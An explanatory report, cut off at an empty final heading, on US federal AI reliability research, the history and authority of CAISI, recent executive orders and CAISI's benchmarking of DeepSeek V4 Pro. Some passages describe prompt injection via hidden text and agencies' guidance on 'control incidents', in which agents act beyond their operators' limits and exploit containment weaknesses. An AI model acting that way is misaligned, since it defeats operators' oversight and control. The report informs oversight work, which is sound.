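# US Federal Research on AI Reliability and Robustness, and Its Relation to a National AI Safety Institute

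## What do reliability, robustness and safety mean here, and which federal bodies are involved?

The United States government funds, and partly carries out, research on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems work dependably, withstand attack and avoid serious harm. The main bodies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy (DOE), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The government founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

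Several proposals would create another research centre or enlarge an existing one. How such a centre would divide the work with CAISI depends on what its sponsors mean by reliability and safety, and on what each agency already has the legal authority and funding to do.

### Reliability, robustness, security and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under the conditions its builders had in mind. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines it, following an international standard, as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. The document is a chapter of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency is now revising. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure,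 a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. The evidence goes out of date when the operator changes the model, the data it draws on or the tools it uses.

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when conditions change or when someone tries to make it fail. Resistance to deliberate attempts is called adversarial robustness. Security means protecting the system, its data and the model itself against unauthorized access, theft and tampering. NIST considers a system safe if it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

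A hypothetical example shows how reliability, robustness and safety differ. Suppose a hospital pharmacy reorders stock with an AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions through software tools. Each order takes 20 steps, such as reading stock levels, checking expiry dates and comparing suppliers, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any one error spoils the order, the chance of a correct order is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. To get 90% of orders right, the agent would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

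Independence between errors is a strong assumption. If the agent misreads the request at the outset in 5% of runs, gets every step of those runs wrong, and makes no other mistakes, each step is still right 95% of the time, but 95% of orders succeed. If it instead makes exactly one error in every run, equally likely to fall on any of the 20 steps, the per-step rate is the same but no order succeeds. A 95% per-step rate is therefore compatible with any order success rate from 0 to 95%, and the pharmacy has to test whole orders to find the actual rate. Correlated errors also make it less useful to have a second copy of the agent check the first. If errors were independent, both copies would go wrong on the same step only 0.25% of the time. But Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates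 underestimates how often they do.

The agent lacks robustness if its accuracy drops when a supplier renames some columns in its catalogue, or when a pharmacist writes "we're running low on" where colleagues write "reorder". If accuracy per step falls to 90%, the share of correct orders falls to 12%, assuming errors at each step are independent. If a supplier hides a sentence in a product description that steers the agent towards its own goods, the agent lacks adversarial robustness. An intruder who steals the agent's password has breached the pharmacy's security. An employee with a valid login who is stealing painkillers might tell the agent to order extra and write off the difference. If the agent does this without error, it is reliable, but its reliability makes the harm worse.

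Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned some of these ideas into measurements. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded each instruction in five ways, and made the agents' tools fail at random with 20% probability. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The pharmacy agent, at 36%, would score about 0.08. To measure robustness, they divide accuracy on altered inputs by ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1, which would give the pharmacy agent about 0.34.

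Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Most models coped well with failing tools. Many still had trouble when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, though the newest did somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, so the size of the gap could well differ with other tasks or set-ups. They did not test deliberate attacks. They also left safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would get a misleadingly high average.

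Official documents use these terms differently. NIST's framework deals with hostile use mainly under security and resilience, where resilience means the ability to recover from an unexpected setback. Congress put resistance to adversarial attacks under "safety and robustness" in the section of the U.S. Code that governs NIST's AI work. The choice of word has also become political. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes an apparent shift in federal policy since January 2025 from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as guarding them against cyberattacks. An agency may therefore drop the word "safety" while continuing much of the same technical work.

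### Five kinds of government work

A government concerned about the pharmacy agent can respond in several ways. It can fund basic research into why a harmless rewording causes a language model to make mistakes. It can develop measurements so that two laboratories testing the same agent for this weakness get the same result. It can test a particular model, perhaps before the developer releases it (a pre-deployment evaluation). It can write a voluntary standard on what a hospital should check before relying on such an agent. Or it can regulate, by requiring the hospital or the developer to make the check and penalizing those that do not.

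The case for public funding is clearest for basic research. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* accepts that companies will fix failures that drive customers away, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice. It argues that they will underinvest in costly work with no early commercial return, such as research into how large models acquire unexpected abilities, and in problems that no single firm is responsible for, such as failures that spread among many firms' agents. The memo is advocacy, but this is the standard argument for public research and does not depend on any particular forecast about AI.

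Measurement science, the study of how to measure something validly and repeatably, differs from testing, though both involve giving tasks to models. The airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used show the difference. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original tasks. When Rabanser's team compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks, agents looked much better at judging their own chances of success on the sound ones, because confident and correct work had been marked wrong under the faulty keys. An office that only runs tests takes on such errors without knowing it, and finding them is the job of measurement science.

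Standards that NIST wrote as advice can acquire legal weight through state law. Fryc observes in *Incentives or Obligations?* that state legislatures increasingly point developers and deployers to frameworks such as NIST's. The federal approach to frontier models is largely voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not create a licensing requirement. However, the same analysis mentions that the Administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

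### The agencies

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, is the national measurement laboratory. It develops measurements and voluntary standards, and tests particular models through CAISI. It does not regulate AI developers.

NSF is an independent agency that funds research, mostly at universities. Nearly all of its work is therefore extramural (done by outsiders the agency pays) rather than intramural (done by its own staff). In AI reliability, it funds basic research.

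DOE funds research and has laboratories and supercomputers to do it. By law it must run a programme to improve the reliability of AI methods relevant to its mission, which includes nuclear weapons as well as energy. It develops measurements and tests models in areas where its laboratories have rare expertise.

DARPA, part of the Department of Defense, funds ambitious, risky, time-limited research programmes that companies and universities carry out. Some of these concern AI that must work while an enemy tries to deceive it. DARPA's programmes often produce ways of measuring progress as a by-product, but writing standards is not its job.

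IARPA does similar work for the intelligence agencies, under the Director of National Intelligence. It also relies on outside teams. Its AI work tends to focus on security, such as whether someone has tampered with a model before an agency uses it.

### Instruments for working with outsiders

Agencies most often use grants, which give a university or other recipient money for research that the agency wants but does not direct in detail. Some agencies can also use "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from most of the usual rules for grants and purchases. The Federation of American Scientists favours these for work with AI companies because they reduce administrative delay. The U.S. Code already allows NIST to use them, as well as grants and cooperative research arrangements.

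A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract for a federal laboratory to work with an outside partner. Both sides may contribute staff, equipment and data, and the partner may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. A CRADA suits cases where a company has a model, the government has specialists, and neither wants the work to involve a subsidy.

A memorandum of understanding is a looser arrangement that records who will do what, often between two agencies. It usually doesn't transfer money or create duties that a court would enforce, but it can prepare for agreements that do transfer money. For example, Congress has authorized DOE to sign such memoranda so that it can do research for the Department of Veterans Affairs and be reimbursed.

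The federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a contractor runs for a sponsoring agency, may be the most important instrument for a new centre. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, explains that many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to these centres because their staff work for the contractor. This is a considerable advantage in a field where companies compete hard for researchers. An FFRDC can also have access to sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor could not see. In return, it must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use this access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

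As of February 2026 there were 41 such centres. DOE sponsored 16 of them, the Department of Defense 10, NSF five and NIST one. Together they spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from NSF's statistical office, NCSES. The centres tend to last a long time. One contractor has run DOE's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. Gallo records complaints associated with this longevity, including weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition, and a drift into work beyond the original mission. Before founding a centre, an agency must establish that neither the government nor the private sector can already meet the need effectively, which could be difficult with CAISI and the DOE laboratories in place.

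### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, is the legal framework for federal AI research. Most of it now forms the U.S. Code chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). Its stated purposes include American leadership in AI research and in the use of trustworthy AI, and the coordination of research among civilian, defence and intelligence agencies. An interagency committee coordinates this research. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy co-chairs the committee with Commerce, NSF or DOE in rotation. The committee must write a strategic plan and update it at least every three years.

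The Act gives specific tasks to the civilian agencies. NSF must fund AI research through competitive awards. DOE must support research on topics that include the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their "assurance, verification, validation, security, and control". NIST must produce and update a voluntary risk management framework, and it may support measurement research. In 2022 Congress also authorized NIST to set up testbeds, which are shared facilities with the computers, data and tools to test AI systems under controlled conditions. The Act has no such sections for DARPA and IARPA, which depend on defence and intelligence law. It also does not mention CAISI, which came later and has had no statute of its own.

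The Act authorizes funding for these tasks, but the money itself must come from an appropriation, which is a separate law. An authorization only creates a programme or sets a ceiling on its funds. For fiscal year 2025, the Act authorized $93.7 million for NIST's AI work, about $1.06 billion for NSF's AI research and education, and about $262 million for DOE's programme. These ceilings cover AI research of every kind, so they are a poor guide to how much went to reliability.

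They also stop at 2025. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains that under House rules a lapsed authorization does not count, so a member may object to an appropriation that relies on it. This is a rule of procedure, so Congress can still appropriate the money, and an appropriation enacted this way in effect carries its own authorization. The Initiative itself is due to end at the start of 2031, ten years after the Act took effect.

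An executive order, by contrast, is an instruction from the president to the agencies. It can have them act quickly under their existing powers, but it cannot appropriate money, and under House rules it does not by itself authorize an appropriation. It is also easy to undo. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on testing frontier models, relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new tasks, such as a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats.

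Supporters of a permanent centre want it established by statute, partly because a statute lasts until Congress changes it. On 18 June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would amend the 2020 Act to create a centre for the research, development and evaluation of AI systems.

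## What is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and what authority does it have?

CAISI tests advanced AI models with their developers' consent, writes voluntary guidance and advises other parts of the government. It cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Because no statute creates it, the White House and the Secretary of Commerce can rename it, change its mission and replace its director without asking Congress, and they have done all three since January 2025. Its official name since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although NIST's website still uses "CAISI" in places.

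### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023 at an AI safety summit in the United Kingdom, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 shortly before. Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024. Others then joined her, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making models act as people intend.

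Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that in its first year the institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and worked with similar bodies abroad. The institute stayed open after President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February and its future was unclear for several months.

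In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research on them (NIST, 2025). In its announcement, quoted by the engineering society ASME in *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never regulated anyone, so in practice the change affected what the center would study and whom it would serve.

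In May 2026 NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the name of the consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organizations that it had set up alongside the institute. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the change to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy programme.

### What the mandate covers

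NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which has six parts. The centre is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards. It is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow the adoption of foreign systems, and look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. It is also to coordinate evaluations with other agencies and represent the United States abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome.

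None of the six parts mentions safety, reliability or robustness. A hospital pharmacy that wanted to know how often its ordering agent gets a whole order right would have no obvious grounds for asking the centre to help, though it might benefit from guidance on protecting the agent from attack.

The centre's work has been broader than this. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 recruitment notice, reports that the AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, covering security research, national security evaluations, analysis of global competition, measurement science, coordination between agencies and voluntary standards. Under security, the notice lists tests of whether attackers can take control of an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Under measurement science, it lists better methods for evaluating a system's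 "capabilities, functionality, and reliability". Examples include checking whether benchmarks are statistically valid and whether one language model can be trusted to grade another, and estimating the uncertainty of a result.

Reliability is therefore part of CAISI's programme, but only as one item within one branch. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: helping AI spread through the economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Measurement science was not among them, though some of it could fit under secure deployment, and the list may not cover everything the centre does. No law requires CAISI to keep working on reliability if a future secretary or director has other priorities.

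### Two directors in four months

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The article reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

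Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, took over the same month, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for only three weeks, also became acting director of CAISI. The department said it expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

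### What the agreements with developers provide

CAISI has access to unreleased models because companies grant it voluntarily. The original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

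Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards, or none. If a tester asks a model how to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that question, but not how much help the model could give without it. That determines how much harm someone could do if they later found a way around the safeguard, or stole the model and removed it. Testing a version without safeguards measures how much help the model could give, and testing the ordinary version measures how well the safeguards work.

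NIST often lacks the expertise to judge a model's answers. A computer scientist can check whether a model's code runs, but may not be able to tell whether its advice on a pathogen would work. CAISI therefore convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. Specialists from across the government may take part in the evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce, while CAISI manages the relationship with the company. CAISI's agreements with companies also allow testing in classified settings, so that an expert can compare a model's output with secret information. NIST describes TRAINS as a source of expertise and does not mention any power to approve or block a model.

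Companies can decline to sign these agreements, and the May announcement does not mention Meta. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a company decides what to do about any weakness CAISI finds. Other parts of the government can also disregard the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

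CAISI may have more leverage through government purchasing. According to NIST, CAISI will help evaluate AI systems during procurement under a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. If a company could lose federal sales over poor results, it would have a commercial reason to fix the weaknesses CAISI finds. CAISI has also signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the non-profit OpenMined.

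### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, four weeks after the new agreements. It created a second way for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI. It gives the main roles to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

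| Task | Who leads | Whom they consult | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | 2 July 2026 |
| Classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House officials, NIST | 1 August 2026 |
| Voluntary framework for access to models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House officials, NIST | 1 August 2026 |
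| Deciding which models count as "covered" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA, Department of Defense | No date |

In outline, a developer can ask the government whether a model is capable enough at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". If the director of the NSA decides that it is, the developer may offer the government up to 30 days to examine it, and the government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get the model afterwards. These partners, which might be companies that run power grids or other critical infrastructure, can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar one. The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to keep organizations from duplicating each other's searches for vulnerabilities and to decide which repairs are most urgent.

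NIST's role is small. The lead agencies must consult its director about the benchmark and the access framework but need not follow the advice. The order does not list NIST among those the NSA consults when deciding which models are covered.

There is a reasonable case for this division of labour, because the NSA has classified knowledge of how governments break into networks, while CAISI's mandate puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations only. But a company could give the same model to CAISI under its agreement and to the NSA under the order, and the order does not specify how the two sets of tests should fit together.

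Secrecy also has drawbacks. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, that the criteria will not go through the public consultation that usually accompanies federal standards, and that foreign developers might hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency. CAISI does consult the public on its own guidance. In November 2026, for example, it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure how much an AI system improves what people can do.

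The order also covers only part of the risk. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* collects comments from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that generally welcomed the order. One of them, Theo Bearman, objects that a threshold based on cyber capabilities could miss a model with dangerous capabilities in biology or chemistry. He also notes that outside evaluators have no apparent role in the benchmarking, and that some already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies allow them. The 30 days are a maximum, so the government could get less time. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and never intend to release.

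The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Ropes & Gray says that if most large companies join, those that stay out may face informal pressure and reputational damage, and participation could become a requirement in practice. Both could be true for different companies, because a large developer that sells to the government has more to lose by refusing than a small one that does not.

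Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders have little way of judging the work that was due by 1 August. On 16 October 2026, however, CAISI, the NSA and CISA publicly released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while a company trains or evaluates AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Actions that an attacker causes through a prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. The agencies advise companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them. They recommend, among other things, giving agents as little access as possible and building ways to shut them down quickly. The practices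 are separate from the framework for access to models, but they show the NSA and CAISI working together on a problem that many researchers would call AI safety.

### The White House takes a larger role

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11) to speed up the use of AI in national security. The Congressional Research Service reports that it tells defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". CAISI's mandate does not mention reliability or robustness. The memorandum also directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could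 include joint testing and research. The Congressional Research Service does not list NIST or the Commerce Department among the bodies assigned this task.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. The order applies only where the law allows, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes. It is almost certainly why CAISI is now called CAISSI. NIST edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after the signing, and the October guidance on incidents already used the name CAISSI. The government could rename CAISI at once because its name was not in a statute, whereas renaming the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, whose name is in a statute, would require Congress to act.

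Little besides the name seems to have changed. The sentence describing the centre as industry's primary point of contact is the same as in June 2025, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

On the day of the renaming order, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump on outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department.

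The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. When Trump announced it, he did not specify its powers or a timetable, and El Cronista found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton has said it will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. By November the White House was saying that Trump had formally established the Force. He had also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

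CAISI's reporting line may have changed. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

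### Has the government sidelined CAISI?

Transformer argues that the administration has sidelined CAISI, citing mainly how the government handled three models in 2026. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally issued the order on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer says the outcome reflected a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks.

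CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Shortly afterwards, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decisions.

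This account is plausible but hard to verify. It relies partly on anonymous sources and other outlets' reporting, and it appears in an article that argues for a stronger CAISI. People may also be influenced by a test result without saying so. CAISI has never had the power to block or approve a model, so one would expect it to be at some distance from these decisions even if the administration valued its work. There seems to be no comparable case from the Biden administration, so it is hard to tell whether CAISI's influence has fallen.

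An institute's influence does not depend only on its formal power. The UK's AI Security Institute also lacks the power to regulate, but Transformer judges it to be more influential within its government than CAISI is within its own. The UK institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. A direct line to the White House could conceivably give CAISI similar influence, but that would depend on whether officials use the line to hear the centre's findings or to control them.

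The reported halt to publication is stronger evidence that the administration has restricted CAISI. Transformer writes that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. According to the Associated Press (AP), Congress began asking for an explanation in August, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research. When the AP asked the White House about the centre, it replied about the Super Intelligence Force and American leadership in AI.

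The halt does not seem to cover everything the centre produces. The centre issued the guidance on incidents in October and the draft on uplift in November. NIST's page for the centre also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The assessment must have appeared after that date, so the halt may have begun late in June, exempted foreign models, or been relaxed later. Outsiders have mainly lost access to the centre's findings about particular models.

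CAISI cannot compel anyone, so leaving assessments unpublished seriously limits its influence. Unpublished assessments can influence only the officials and companies that receive them, while publication can also influence buyers, researchers, journalists and Congress, even when the company and the White House would prefer to ignore the findings. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed report on how to extract dangerous information from a model could help someone do so, but CAISI could publish a summary without the dangerous details.

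CAISI has therefore been "sidelined" in the sense that it has little say over the most important decisions and can no longer freely publish its findings. But Transformer's own sources say that it continues to test and study frontier models, and the article describes its technical staff, including Christiano, as among the strongest in Washington. The article also mentions reports that CAISI will play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards for AI models that the White House is preparing.

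The September accord makes the centre's future role harder to predict. The accord encourages companies to hire their own outside evaluators, and Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn told the Associated Press that it is unclear what government testing should add if they do. Government testing might add independence, since a company can limit what a hired evaluator sees or stop using it. But CAISI also needs the companies' consent to access their models, so it only partly avoids this problem.

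Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced the AI Security and Innovation Act, Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law. A statute would protect the publication of CAISI's assessments only if it required CAISI to publish them.

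## How does CAISI test AI models, and what has it found?

CAISI's most detailed public results concern Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its 2026 evaluations, the best of these models were roughly six to eight months behind the best American ones in overall capability and generally did less to prevent misuse. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart jointly tested models before their release. NIST's public announcements list only a handful of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations.

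### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The AI Action Plan had directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers capability and cost but not safeguards.

CAISI chose nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them before seeing any results, so it could not pick tests because DeepSeek had done badly on them. Seven of the nine are public. The other two are PortBench, which CAISI built, and a set of puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation shows only to a few outside parties.

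CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends and the longest reasoning the model allows. A mistake in this set-up could make the model look worse than it is, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark. For tasks that require tools, it gave every model the same agent software and a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Hosting the models is a bottleneck. According to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, NIST was looking in February for companies that could quickly host newly released open-weight models for CAISI without keeping the data.

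For closed American models, CAISI can use versions with weaker safeguards that developers provide. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, says that the American models used in capability tests had no "system-level" safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests and answers. They still had "model-level" safeguards, which are the refusals that developers train into a model. A model might therefore have refused some tasks that it could have done, so the scores may understate what it could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

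CAISI combines the benchmark scores with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI gives each domain equal weight and converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

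| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
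| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

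If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, rated 199 points higher, has about a 76% chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rated 460 points higher than V4 Pro, has a 93% chance.

To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted the ability of 35 models against their release dates, using results from 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

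Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro outscored Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, all in science or mathematics, and trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the hacking exercises, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking exercises and estimated its results on the rest. The mathematics tests are also of little use for comparing the models, since all four models scored at least 90% on each.

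A single number cannot represent such an uneven profile. CAISI's formula gives a model with higher ability a better chance on every task, so Opus 4.6 should have beaten V4 Pro on all of them. CAISI says it chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well. A single number may be good enough for tracking a country's progress, but the separate scores are more useful to someone choosing a model for mathematics.

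To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American model similar to V4 Pro in quality and price. It excluded models that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out what buyers pay for failed attempts. If each attempt costs $1 and 40% succeed, a buyer pays an average of $2.50 per success.

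### Security and safeguards

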